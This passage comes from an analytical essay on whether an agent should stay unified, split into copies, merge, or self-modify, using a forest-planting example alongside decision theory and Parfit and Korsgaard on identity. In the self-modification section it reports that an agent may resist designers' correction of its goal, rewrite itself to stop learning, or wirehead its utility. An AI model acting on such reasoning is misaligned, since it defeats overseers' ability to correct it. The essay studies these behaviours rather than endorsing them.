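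The agent with k = 150 refused every certain split only because it could gain at most 100 points of forest. Suppose it looks after five valleys, its information about each is 20 minutes old, and the valleys' values add up while the bonus for unity stays the same. It would now lose 166 points by staying single, so it splits too. An agent with a lexical preference for unity would not split for any number of valleys. It could avoid acting on old information by staying in one valley, but then it would lose whatever it could have grown in the others.

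These figures may also overstate the centre's performance, because they assume that old information is never worse than a coin toss. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that a controller that reacts too slowly will overcorrect, and can do worse than no controller at all. A centre that keeps sending water to slopes where it has since rained could do more harm than one that left the gates alone.

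### How far one decision-maker can reach

Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and no signal can go faster. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars from Earth, and more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the sun. When a centre's order arrives, the information it is based on is at least as old as the round trip. For the sluice gate, a round trip of 2.2 minutes corresponds to a distance of about 20 million kilometres, roughly fifty times the distance to the moon.

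So the speed of light alone would never be a reason for the agent to split over such a gate on Earth, where a signal can reach the far side of the planet and return in about 0.13 seconds. But the distance limit shrinks as conditions change faster. If the condition flipped a thousand times a second, the same calculation would favour splitting beyond about 17 kilometres.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures how spread out a system is by the ratio

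S = length / (signal speed × time for one processing step)

A human brain is about 0.1 metres long and its signals travel at about 100 metres a second, so a signal crosses it in about a thousandth of a second. A step takes about as long, so S is about 1. He estimates that S is about 3 for the Internet and about 40 billion for Zeus, a hypothetical computer in the form of a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Another of his designs, Chronos, is a ball only about 100 kilometres in size, but its parts work on the timescale of nuclear reactions, so its S is billions of times higher than Zeus's. An agent can therefore become less unified by thinking faster, even if it also becomes smaller.

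It can also stay unified at almost any size if it runs slowly enough. Sandberg calculates that a human-like mind running at normal speed could be at most 30,000 kilometres across before delays slowed it down. His blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* gives a limit of about 25 steps a second for a planet-sized machine whose parts stay synchronised. Zeus's components could switch every trillionth of a second, so keeping them synchronised at every step would make them about 40 billion times slower.

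Slower computers also produce less heat, so they can be larger. An agent of fixed size becomes more unified when it slows down, but one that uses the slowdown to grow as large as possible ends up more divided. In one of the post's examples, a machine running at about 3% of full speed gives off a thousandth of the heat, and its maximum radius rises from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The radius of each part that can stay synchronised grows only about 32-fold, so the largest possible machine contains about 32,000 times as many separate parts as before.

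### What pooling adds

Earlier objections to splitting included that a detective can see a crime that no single hotel worker could, and that solving similar problems together saves work. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* (1999), Van Zandt and Radner analyse related gains for a firm that must estimate total demand across many sales offices. What the firm learns about one office may help it predict others, so it can use the same processing for several estimates. And if demand rises in some offices as it falls in others, total demand varies proportionally less than demand at the individual offices.

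Suppose the forest agent has nine planting stations, and each station's need for seedlings varies independently with a standard deviation of 10. If each station keeps its own reserve of two standard deviations, the stations need 180 spare seedlings in total. A shared reserve of two standard deviations needs only 60, because the standard deviation of the total need is 10 × √9, or 30. But somebody has to add up the nine needs and send the seedlings to the right stations, and both take time.

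Sometimes the information is useless until someone combines it. Suppose that two distant stations each have a gauge that reads high or low with equal probability, and that a gate should be open only if the readings match. A decision-maker that sees only one gauge will be right half the time, on average. If each reading flips independently at a rate of 0.05 a minute, a centre that receives both readings after d minutes is right with probability (1 + e^(−0.2d))/2. This is above 50% at every delay, so splitting is never more accurate here, although at a delay of 20 minutes the centre's advantage is less than one percentage point.

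Most decisions don't need so much pooling. In *Allocation of Resources in Large Teams*, Arrow and Radner (1979) consider many production processes that share resources. A central manager with full information allocates the resources, and a local manager makes a further decision about each process. Arrow and Radner compare local managers who know only their own conditions with local managers who know everyone's. If conditions are independent and follow the same distribution, the extra information adds almost nothing to average output in a large team. The forest agent could then divide its water centrally and leave pruning to local decision-makers with almost no loss. The result would not apply to the two gauges, because the right action at one place depends on conditions at both.

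Even the central decision may need only a few messages. In a model by Groves and Radner (1972), one exchange of prices and demands between a resource manager and the enterprises is as effective as much fuller communication. A station might need to report only how much water it would use at a given price, without describing its soil and weather.

### The time it takes to combine information

Processing information also causes delay. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, measures an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. One processor needs 63 additions in a row to add up 64 readings. With 32 processors, each adds a pair in the first round, then 16 of them add pairs of those results, and so on until the total is ready after six rounds. More processors can't shorten this, because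 each round has to wait for the one before.

Van Zandt bases a model of hierarchies on this kind of delay. An office that divides a resource among s recipients adds (s − 1)bᴸ to the organisation's results, in suitable units, where L is the age of the office's information and b is the share of the information's value that survives each period. Delays build up through the levels, so offices near the top have the oldest information.

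Suppose the forest agent has 64 plots whose water needs keep changing. Combining readings from n plots takes log₂ n periods, and each level of offices adds one more. A single office over all 64 plots has information that is seven periods old. If eight local offices look after eight plots each, their information is four periods old, but a central office that divides the water among them uses information that is eight periods old. Each office also reduces the result by 0.3 points for every plot or office directly below it. The table gives the net result for three arrangements.

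| Arrangement | Information loses 1% of its value per period | Loses 10% | Loses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office for all 64 plots | 39.5 | 10.9 | −6.0 |
| Central office above eight local offices | 38.7 | 18.2 | 2.5 |
| Eight local offices with no centre | 34.6 | 17.5 | 3.7 |

The single office does best when conditions change slowly, and the mixed arrangement does best at the middle rate. When conditions change fastest, even the central office isn't worth having, because it adds only 1.2 points and costs 2.4. This fits Van Zandt's general finding that faster change favours smaller organisations that leave more decisions to lower levels. In his model, if offices cost nothing to run, joining separate organisations under a central office would always help, however old its information was.

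Van Zandt finds that faster managers have the opposite effect to a faster-changing world, so an agent that thinks faster should become more centralised. Sandberg thinks the reasons to decentralise get stronger if local processing speeds up and communication doesn't. The two conclusions are compatible because faster thinking reduces the time needed to combine readings but not the time needed to transmit them. An agent can therefore use extra speed to act as a single unit when its main delay is computation, but not when it is spread across the solar system.

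The evidence from firms is also ambiguous. Van Zandt and Radner cite a 1994 study that linked information technology to smaller firms, although faster processing by itself should allow larger ones. They suggest that the technology may also make a firm's competitors faster, so the firm's information goes out of date sooner.

### Quick decisions apart and slow ones together

In the earlier example of the computers on Earth and Mars, if a signal takes 8 minutes each way, a centre on Earth controls a gate on Mars using information that is 16 minutes old by the time its command arrives. At the rate of change assumed earlier, the centre is right only 60% of the time, compared with 90% for a decision-maker on Mars. But if a condition flips only once in ten years on average, information that old is wrong about three times in a million, so the computers lose almost nothing by deciding such matters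 together.

The greater the distance, the more slowly a condition must change for a centre to track it reliably. A signal's round trip to a station near the closest star takes about 8.5 years. With that delay, a centre would be right only 59% of the time about a condition that flips once a decade, but 99% of the time about one that flips once in a thousand years. The agent could remain a single decision-maker for its thousand-year plans and split into two for everything faster.

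Large organisations have long given power to local units. Sandberg notes that an empire can't hold a province that has time to entrench itself before the capital's army arrives, and that one solution is to give power to local governors. He also warns that fast local units may find the slow centre a hindrance and have a reason to break away. Copies of an agent that share a goal would have a reason to break away only if doing so served that goal.

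The human brain has a similar structure. As Sandberg describes it, fast, low-level systems handle much of perception and behaviour, and slower, higher-level ones step in when needed. People still experience themselves as unified, and they consistently take conscious credit for actions that lower levels began. He conjectures that a much larger mind could keep its high-level unity in the same way while most of its activity happened at faster levels. If so, an agent that experiences itself as a single decision-maker may consist of many decision-makers when it makes quick choices.

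This makes a preference for staying single ambiguous until the agent specifies which decisions must remain joint. If it only wants one decision-maker to settle the long-term plan, it can spread over the solar system and give up almost nothing to stay single. If it also wants one decision-maker to control every gate, it may have to give up 33 points per valley. An agent could therefore seem to value unity very highly or hardly at all, depending on which decisions someone asked it about.

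### Whether one mind can have the benefits of many

A September 2026 essay on whether individuality can survive advanced AI introduces the "internalization gap", the benefit of having several independent minds that a single mind can't reproduce by running subordinate minds inside itself. If the gap is zero, one large mind can create a specialist for every task while keeping control of resources and goals, much as a body contains both liver cells and neurons. An agent with only an object-level goal should give up no more than the gap to keep its parts independent.

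There are reasons to expect some gap. Copying another agent's strategy may fail if the strategy depends on that agent's position. For example, nobody would obey an ordinary person who repeated a president's orders word for word. Independent minds may also try ideas that a central mind would not have thought of. A single mind could imitate this by sending out semi-independent parts and reabsorbing them later, but it would have to leave them alone long enough to find something new.

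Distance also forces some independence, but the essay estimates only a modest amount. Empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months, so signal delays of hours should not prevent one mind from controlling the solar system. The sluice-gate calculation seems to conflict with this, but it concerns quick decisions, which such a mind could leave to local deputies.

The essay also considers which forms would survive strong competition. In a simple model, the share of agents with a given way of behaving is proportional to e^(βS), where S is now how successful that behaviour is and β is the strength of selection. If single and split agents differ by 0.1 in S, the more successful form outnumbers the other by about 2.7 to 1 at a β of 10, and by about 22,000 to 1 at a β of 100. If they are equally successful, they are equally common at any β.

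Different organisational forms can persist together where form does not affect success, or where selection is too weak for a small difference to matter. They can also persist if each form does better when it is rare. For example, if most agents are split and miss slow, large-scale patterns, a unified agent may do well by finding them, until unified agents are so common that few unnoticed patterns remain. Stronger selection then keeps the mixture near its balance instead of eliminating one form.

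Exact equality is probably as rare here as it was between particular plans. Even where single and split agents are equally successful, we can't infer from this what the surviving agents want. Each might strongly prefer its own form, because selection can't act on a preference that never changes the result.

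## Whether copies and successors keep the same goal

The arguments for splitting and for succession assume that the new agents will want what the original wanted. According to *What fully automated firms will look like*, a firm run by copies of its chief executive would have no principal-agent problem, meaning no employee would pursue interests other than the firm's. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* predicts similar gains from copies of an AI that all serve the same person. But copies' goals can diverge after they start running, and some goals make even perfect copies rivals.

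### Goals that make copies rivals

Suppose two copies of an agent each control a valve on a tank holding 10 units of water. Each can share the water or try to seize it. If both share, each gets 5 units. If only one tries to seize the water, that copy gets 9 units, the other gets none, and 1 unit spills. If both try to seize it, each gets 2 units and 6 spill.

If each copy has the indexical goal "that I have the water", the payoffs are as follows, with the first copy's payoff listed first.

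| Goal: "that I have the water" | Second copy shares | Second copy seizes |
|---|---|---|
| First copy shares | 5, 5 | 0, 9 |
| First copy seizes | 9, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever the other does, each copy gets more by seizing. So both seize and get 2, although both could have had 5.

Now suppose that each copy wants the valley forested, and that all the water that doesn't spill goes to the trees. The water ends up in the same places as before, but the payoffs are different.

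| Goal: "that the valley be forest" | Second copy shares | Second copy seizes |
|---|---|---|
| First copy shares | 10, 10 | 9, 9 |
| First copy seizes | 9, 9 | 4, 4 |

Each copy in the second pair does better by sharing, whatever the other does. The copying was perfect in both cases, but the first pair are rivals from the moment they start running because the "I" in their goal refers to a different agent in each copy.

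Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) prove a related result in *Impossibility Results in AI*. If a self-interested agent is accidentally cloned, neither clone can perfectly control the other. This could happen if an agent moves itself to another computer and fails to delete the old version, or if the link between its parts breaks when each part has the full program. They define an agent's "locus of self" by the information used to calculate its reward, and call the agent self-interested if all this information is private to one running copy. The clones are functionally identical, neither has priority, and each wants the same scarce resource for itself.

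The proof is only a sketch, and its conclusion is modest. One clone may still control the other in some circumstances, and clones can cooperate without perfect control. The definition of self-interest may be more useful than the theorem, because it shows that a goal can be indexical without appearing so. If the forest agent's reward counts only the trees that its own camera can see, the agent is self-interested by this definition, even if its designers would describe its goal as "that the valley be forest".

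The theorem has an exception for agents with a flexible locus of self. If each clone's idea of itself expands to include the other, their goals can match again. But they then have to recognise each other, and an intruder might pass itself off as a clone. Suppose a forest agent can share ten units of water equally with another agent or seize nine units for itself. A real clone would use its half on trees, while an intruder would use it on a golf course. If r is the probability that the other agent is a real clone, sharing is worth 10r + 5(1 − r) and seizing is worth 9. The agent should share only if r is above 0.8.

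Even rivals may cooperate if they expect to make the same choice. Suppose a copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, and let p be the probability that they choose the same thing. For an agent with the indexical goal, sharing is worth 5p and seizing is worth 2p + 9(1 − p), so it shares if p is above 0.75. Brcic and Yampolskiy doubt that this reasoning, known as superrationality, is reliable. It requires simple games and exactly the same conditions, and human minds don't achieve it even though they work in quite similar ways. They accept that an agent that copies itself on purpose can commit both copies in advance. If the original makes sharing a fixed rule before copying itself, each copy gets 5.

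### What copies learn apart

Copies with the same object-level goal start with the same beliefs but soon gather different evidence. Suppose the forest agent considers it equally likely that pines or oaks will do better in the valley. It sends one copy north and one south, and each plants three test plots. Each plot is twice as likely to favour the better species as the worse one. All three northern plots favour pines, and all three southern plots favour oaks. The northern copy is then about 89% confident in pines, and the southern copy is equally confident in oaks. The copies will order different seedlings for the whole valley, although neither has made a mistake and both want the same forest.

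The copies can easily resolve this disagreement by exchanging results. If they trust each other's reports, the evidence cancels out and both return to 50%. In the theory of teams, members share beliefs as well as interests. Copies that have been apart for a year may share only interests, but they can restore shared beliefs by communicating.

Disagreement about what the goal requires is harder to resolve. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a medieval believer whose most important goal is for his soul to go to heaven. If he learns that souls and heaven don't exist, he can drop the goal or replace it with something similar, such as avoiding torture while alive. To keep the goal exactly as it was, he would have to base his actions on ever more convoluted suppositions about a world in which God exists. Ngo concludes that an agent can't fully preserve its goals unless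 it also keeps the concepts it used to express them.

The forest agent may face a milder version of this problem. Suppose it learns that the valley's original tree species can't survive the coming climate. One copy decides that "forest" means any woodland that will last, and plants species from further south. The other takes it to mean the original species, and tries to cool and irrigate a small reserve. They may agree on every fact about trees and climate and still disagree about which plan achieves the goal, so exchanging evidence won't settle the disagreement.

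A single agent faces the same problem over time, because it might also adopt either interpretation. It would at least pursue one at a time, rather than have one copy plant trees that the other digs up. But it may change its interpretation without noticing, whereas copies that disagree know there is something to discuss.

Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as parties that bargain over how to change, with later versions of the agent respecting agreements that earlier ones made. He admits that these agreements lack an obvious enforcer, but tentatively answers that an agent which breaks its predecessors' commitments has no reason to expect its successors to keep its own. Copies could reason similarly and agree, before they separate, on how to settle disputes about what counts as a forest. But the agreement would have to cover discoveries that none of them had foreseen.

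### Successors that an agent writes for itself

An agent that can rewrite its own program can choose its successor's goal directly. Bostrom's argument about goal-content integrity implies that the agent will leave the goal unchanged. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* applies the argument to an agent that maximises a utility function and can predict which actions would change that function.

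*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows when this argument works. In its model, one part of every action affects the world, and the other selects the policy, or the utility function, that the agent will use at the next step. The paper compares three ways an agent might evaluate its options.

- A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
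- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if its present policy would stay in control.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts that its later actions will follow whatever policy it installs.

Suppose the forest agent can earn a utility of 0.6 a year by planting trees, and each year counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If it keeps its goal, the total is 0.6/(1 − 0.9), or 6. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give the highest value, 1, to every possible outcome. It would plant trees in the first year and then have no reason to continue, so suppose it stops.

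| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent counts every year as worth 1, because its new function will rate it that way. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the rewrite, because it wrongly expects the planting to continue afterwards. The realistic agent expects 0.6 in the first year and nothing after that.

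Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent always does best by adopting a utility function that rates everything as perfect. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility permanently to 1. In the worst case, such an agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its new utility. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it rewrites itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it installs will also choose optimally by the original utility function.

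Even given the last result, a realistic agent may replace its program with a faster one that behaves in the same way. The model also assumes that utility does not depend on how the agent has rewritten itself, which is the earlier condition U(x, s) = u(x) applied to the agent's own code. The agent therefore places no final value on its present program. So a rational agent can protect its goal without any structural preference for staying as it is.

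The theorem has several limits. It assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and gets exactly the successor it selects. A successor may also act badly in situations that the agent could reach only by doing something it would never choose to do. This is harmless in the model, but a real agent might reach such a situation by mistake. Preserving the original utility function is good only if that function was right. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers want it to refine its goal as it learns, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

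They also assume that the world does not react to how the agent rewrites itself. This excludes some cases in which changing a goal serves that goal, such as the earlier case of an agent that changes its goal to win others' trust, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) also mentions. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes another, in which a more powerful AI kidnaps an AI that wants to make paperclips and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captive should consider which choice will lead to more paperclips.

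For instance, suppose a captor will leave the valley bare if the forest agent refuses to give up its goal, but will plant half the valley if the agent agrees. The agent should accept, judging by its present goal. An agent that reasons correctly may therefore end up with a successor that doesn't share its goal.

### Whether an agent must keep its goal

Everitt's realistic agent keeps its goal because it judges the future by its present utility function. It is disputed whether every rational agent must keep its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler call this means-rationality and distinguish it from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. They argue that means-rationality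 does not require an agent to keep its goal.

Suppose the forest agent learns on Monday that it will lose its wish for a forest overnight unless it presses a button. It plants the trees due that day but doesn't press the button. On Tuesday it no longer wants a forest, so it stops planting. Southan and colleagues conclude that in abandoning its goal, the agent never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time. They call this the timing problem for the claim that a rational agent will preserve its goals.

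The obvious objection is that the agent went wrong on Monday by deciding not to press the button. It still wanted a forest and knew there would be none unless it kept wanting one, so pressing the button was a necessary means to a goal it had at the time.

Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to ensure that it will later lack the means to its goal. If the forest agent sold its only shovel on Monday, it would fail on Tuesday at something it still wanted. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. In that case the agent fails only after giving up the goal, so it never fails at a goal it still has.

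A critic answers that means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means, whether or not it later counts as having failed. Luck can make rational people fail and irrational people succeed. If the agent can see on Monday that the valley will stay bare unless it presses the button, it is irrational not to press it, even if nobody will be disappointed on Tuesday.

The disagreement seems to depend on what the goal is. If the goal is "that the valley be forest", a bare valley is a failure, whatever the agent wants by then. The goal "that I never fail at a goal I still have" is indexical, and the agent can achieve it by abandoning the forest, after which a bare valley no longer counts as a failure. If the forest agent has only the first goal, the critic is right that it has a reason to press the button.

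Others object that the argument describes a short-sighted agent, which considers only what it can achieve at each step. Southan and colleagues deny that their argument depends on this. An agent could look ahead, see that the valley will be bare, and judge that this won't matter because it will no longer want a forest. But then it is not using its present utility function as Everitt's realistic agent does. Everitt's agent counts a bare valley as a loss whether or not it will mind when the time comes.

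Another objection is that an agent doesn't have a goal if it doesn't care whether that goal will be achieved. If an employee says her goal is to finish a report but doesn't mind whether she finishes it, her boss may doubt that it is her goal. The reply is that a goal is an end that an agent pursues for its own sake, and that a very advanced AI might not care about its ends in a human way. If so, the theorem about realistic agents has little bearing on such an AI, because it applies only to agents that maximise a utility function.

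The agent may also be irrational over the two days without being irrational on either day. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's idea that a person may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it. An agent that takes up a new sixty-year project every Monday and abandons it every Tuesday would never finish anything, which looks like a defect even if each day's choices are rational. Tenenbaum's idea was not a response to the timing problem, but critics could use it to accept the claim about each moment and still reject the conclusion.

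Southan and colleagues agree that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that agents will abandon their goals. But if their argument is right, rationality doesn't guarantee that even the original agent will keep its goal. An agent that refuses to split because a copy might lose interest in the forest must therefore also consider the chance that it will lose interest itself.

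### Merging into a joint successor

Merging is the reverse of splitting. In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compares the choice facing two AIs that want to cooperate to the choice facing two corporations. Corporations that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that everyone in the new company works for its benefit. Dai suggests that merging might be much more attractive for AIs, because they could create a third AI to act for both.

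Each AI would need to be sure that their successor matched what they had agreed on. Tim Freeman proposed a way to do this, known as secure joint construction. The two AIs first bargain over the program that the successor will run. They then build it together, and each watches the process to make sure the other doesn't alter it. Finally, both transfer their resources to the successor and shut down.

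One AI might still cheat by keeping its resources after the other has handed them over. To prevent this, they can program the successor to carry out the joint plan only if both AIs transfer their resources. If only one does, the successor acts as that AI would have acted alone, so the first AI to transfer loses nothing by going first.

A partial version of this could help the two rivals at the water tank. Suppose each can hand control of its valve to a machine they built together, without shutting down. The machine shares the water if it controls both valves and seizes what it can if it controls only one. If both hand over control, each gets 5 units. If only one does, the other gets at most 2. So neither gains by holding out once the other has handed over control. The full version would not suit these rivals, because an agent that wants to have the water itself can't have it after shutting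 down, unless it counts the successor as itself.

The parties must also agree on the successor's goal. A common proposal is to give it a weighted average of their utility functions. Suppose one agent wants as much water as possible for the northern valley and another wants it for the southern valley. If their successor gives even slightly more weight to one agent's goal, it will send all the water to that agent's valley. With equal weights, it is indifferent between every way of dividing the water. Ngo uses a similar example about cake to argue that a weighted average does not respect each party's interests separately.

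The example depends on each unit of water being worth as much as the last. If the value of water to each valley were the square root of the amount, equal weights would lead to an equal split, with a total value of √5 + √5, or about 4.5, compared with about 3.2 for sending everything to one valley. Even without diminishing returns, the northern and southern agents might both expect to gain from a successor that sends the water wherever it is cheaper to deliver, provided each valley is equally likely to be the cheaper one. But once they know which valley is cheaper, the other valley's agent has a strong reason to break the agreement.

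Ngo's broader objection is about power. Suppose a married couple divide their decisions between them. If they can't always consult each other, some of their decisions will conflict, and both may end up worse off than necessary. They could avoid this by letting one of them decide everything while taking account of the other's interests. But the person giving up control would have to trust the other completely, because the one in charge would no longer have a selfish reason to consider their partner. So people usually each keep some power and accept some inconsistency. Countries do much the same when they accept the inefficiency of democratic competition.

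Secure joint construction seems to avoid this problem, since neither party has to put the other in charge. Ngo replies that it works only if the goals are explicit enough to combine. If an AI's goals are somewhere in a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other party can inspect every number in the network without learning what the AI wants. A party could also rewrite itself before bargaining. If the northern agent made itself regard any result below eight units as a disaster, it could truthfully prove that it needed eight, and a merger based on present goals would reward it for this. The parties might instead use records of each other's training to find out what each originally wanted, though Ngo doubts that an AI can reliably detect deception by an equally intelligent one.

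Ngo therefore prefers what he calls coalitional agency, in which the parts of a larger agent keep some influence. In *Coalitional agency*, he compares this to the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has since balanced their rights against the benefits of central power. Such an agent may be less consistent than one with a single utility function, but its parts are more likely to agree to join.

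Copies that still have the same object-level goal don't need to bargain, because any weighted average of two identical utility functions is the same function. They can merge as easily as they split. If their goals have drifted apart, they have to negotiate a merger as strangers would, and both might reject the result. An agent that plans to split now and merge later should therefore ask how long its copies can be apart before they disagree about the goal.

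### When doubt about the goal favours staying single

These failures can give an agent an instrumental reason to remain a single agent, even if its goal is purely object-level. In the earlier example, the forest agent expected a forest worth 60 as one decision-maker and 75 as three copies. Suppose each agent, including the original, has some independent chance of losing the goal. If the single agent loses it, the valley stays bare, but if any of the three copies loses it, that copy ruins the whole valley.

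| Chance that each agent loses the goal | Expected value with one agent | Expected value with three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 59.4 | 72.8 |
| 5% | 57.0 | 64.3 |
| 10% | 54.0 | 54.7 |
| 20% | 48.0 | 38.4 |

The agent should split only if the chance that a copy loses the goal is below about 10.6%. The result depends heavily on how much harm one copy can do. If a copy that loses the goal simply stops work, and any remaining copy can do everything, three copies are worth 74.4 even when the chance is 20%.

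The risk also grows with time. If each agent has a 1% chance a year of losing the goal, its cumulative risk passes 10.6% after a little more than eleven years. Over the sixty-year project, a single agent has a 55% chance of keeping the goal, which makes its expected value 32.8. There is a 16% chance that all three copies keep it, which makes their expected value 12.3, so the agent should remain a single agent.

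But the copies can check one another. If they compare goals often enough to catch and repair nine in ten lapses before any harm is done, each copy's yearly risk falls to 0.1%. Their expected value over sixty years then rises to 62.6, nearly twice that of a single agent with nobody to check it. This removes the reason to stay single, since even a single agent that could monitor itself equally well would expect only 56.5.

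Checking fails if all the copies lose the goal together, for instance because they share a flaw or make the same mistake about what a forest is. But in that case, having three copies doesn't make losing the goal more likely. If they always lose it together, at 1% a year, the three copies are worth 41.0 over sixty years, which is still better than 32.8.

An agent whose goal is "that I have the water" gains nothing by checking that its copies have kept the goal, because even a copy that has kept it perfectly is a rival for the water. Such an agent has a reason to stay single unless it can bind the copies to share before they start, or its idea of itself includes them.

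## Who chooses when an agent chooses its own boundaries

The calculations so far assumed one forest agent, with one utility function, comparing the forms it might take. Decision theory also usually starts with an agent and ranks its options. But if the agent can split, merge or hand over to a successor, the options differ in which agents will exist, and the theory doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

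Splitting seems easier than merging, because one agent exists before the choice and can use its present utility function, including any bonus k for staying single. Even so, the size of k may depend on what the agent thinks will become of it. An agent that regards splitting as death has a reason to set k much higher than one that regards it as growth. When three copies that have diverged consider merging, they have three different rankings, and no single agent exists to choose between them until they merge.

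### Parfit on dividing in two

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses an operation that David Wiggins imagined. Surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body. Both of the resulting people have his character and seem to remember his life. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so the man would presumably survive if surgeons transplanted one half and destroyed the other. It is less clear what happens to him if both transplants work.

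If he doesn't survive, the success of the second transplant turns survival into death, and Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" If he survives as only one of the two people, nothing could make him that one rather than the other, because the halves are exactly alike. If he survives as both, the two could still live at opposite ends of the earth. If they fought a duel and a bullet killed one of them, we would have to ask whether it was murder, suicide or one of each, and how many people were left alive.

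Parfit denies that identity is what matters in survival. Identity is a one-to-one relation, but he argues that the man's relation to each of the resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, and that the only difference is that there are two of them. He compares someone who regards the operation as death to a man who thinks that taking a drug to double his years of life would be death. Division also gives the man extra years, but they run concurrently.

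He also describes a temporary division, in which a student near the end of a maths exam sees two ways to solve the last problem. She disconnects the halves of her brain, works on one calculation with each, then reconnects them and writes out the better answer. The forest agent would do much the same if it split to try two planting plans and merged afterwards.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit treats personal identity as psychological continuity plus uniqueness. *Personal identity and division* (Speaks, 2018) uses a numerical example to show how little uniqueness seems to matter. If each transplant has a 60% chance of success, a patient who has one transplant has a 60% chance of surviving. With two, there is a 48% chance that exactly one succeeds and a 36% chance that both do. If a double success counts as death, the patient should have only one transplant, because having two would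 lower the chance of survival from 60% to 48%. But most people would surely want both, which gives an 84% chance that at least one succeeds.

We can also work out how strongly a patient must value uniqueness to refuse the second transplant. Let a single success be worth 1, total failure 0 and a double success d. Having both transplants is then worth 0.48 + 0.36d, which is more than the 0.6 from having only one whenever d is above one third. So the patient should refuse only if surviving twice is worth less than a third as much as surviving once.

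A patient with a d of 0.8 prefers to be the only survivor, but can still agree with Parfit that division is nothing like death. Parfit argues against treating the loss of uniqueness as the loss of everything, but his argument does not show that uniqueness must be worth nothing, and he calls the difference between one survivor and two "interesting".

The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both continuity and identity as what matters. On his view, people consist of parts spread over time, and two people who will later separate can share their earlier parts. So two people shared the man's body all along, and both survive the operation. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, replies that continuity and identity can't always coincide, because continuity can hold between one person and many and can come in degrees, while identity can do neither. Applied to software, Lewis's view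 also has the odd result that the number of forest agents running today would depend on how many copies someone makes next year.

The argument from division doesn't show that copying a program is as good as survival. Parfit (1993) points out that someone could accept the argument and still think it matters greatly that enough of the original brain continues to exist, since each of the resulting people has half of it. A program copied to a new computer has no such physical link to the original, so Parfit needs a further argument, which Speaks also sets out. The brain seems to matter more than the rest of the body only because it carries a person's psychology. If something else carried the psychology equally well, there would be little reason to mind the change.

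Parfit's sleeping pill example also applies to an agent restored from a backup. Some sleeping pills erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep, so a person who solves a practical problem in that half hour has to leave a letter for the morning, as if writing to someone else. If the forest agent fails at 12:30 and restarts from a copy saved at noon, it is in the same position. Parfit thinks it would be only a little better if the memories survived.

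### Unity for the sake of acting

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, a 1989 reply to Parfit, Korsgaard accepts for the sake of argument that no deep fact makes her the same subject as whoever wakes up in her body tomorrow, but argues that she still has practical reasons to regard herself as one agent.

At any moment, a person has conflicting motives but only one body to act with. After surgeons cut the link between the halves of his brain to treat epilepsy, one man tried to hug his wife with one arm while the other arm pushed her away. If the halves can't work together, neither can get anything done. People who deliberate also can't just wait to see which desire wins. They have to think of themselves as something over and above their desires that chooses among them for reasons.

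Korsgaard argues that a person's unity over time comes from their plans. Careers, friendships and even healthy habits take time, and anyone who pursues them already identifies with the person who will carry them on. She therefore reverses the usual explanation: "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

This seems to rule out indifference to unity, because an agent that isn't unified can't act. But having only one body is a reason to settle on one action for that body. Three forest copies with three sets of planting machines can each decide what their own machines do. They need a joint decision only where their actions would interfere, for instance at a shared sluice gate. A sixty-year plan also needs something to carry it on, and a successor can do that.

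Korsgaard's examples support this reading. She accepts that there are "agents of different sizes", since groups form themselves into companies and states when they need to act as a unit. She calls the human body the basic kind of agent, but only given present technology. In a society imagined by Thomas Nagel, everyone over thirty is replicated in new matter once a year and so never ages. Korsgaard counts each series of replicas as one person, because it can carry out unified plans and keep up relationships. She doesn't count several copies that exist at once as one person, because they "would not necessarily lead a common life". But forest copies that share a plan and make their main decisions together might well lead such a life.

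Acting together does not require a single stream of consciousness either. People with split brains usually behave normally after the operation, because the two halves of the brain find other ways to communicate. When one half turns the neck to look at something, the other feels the tug and looks too. Korsgaard adds that two people who can communicate may become a single agent for a particular activity.

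Her argument therefore shows that something unified has to make each choice, and that long plans need continuity. An agent can accept both points and still be indifferent to whether the unified thing is one program, a committee of copies or a line of successors.

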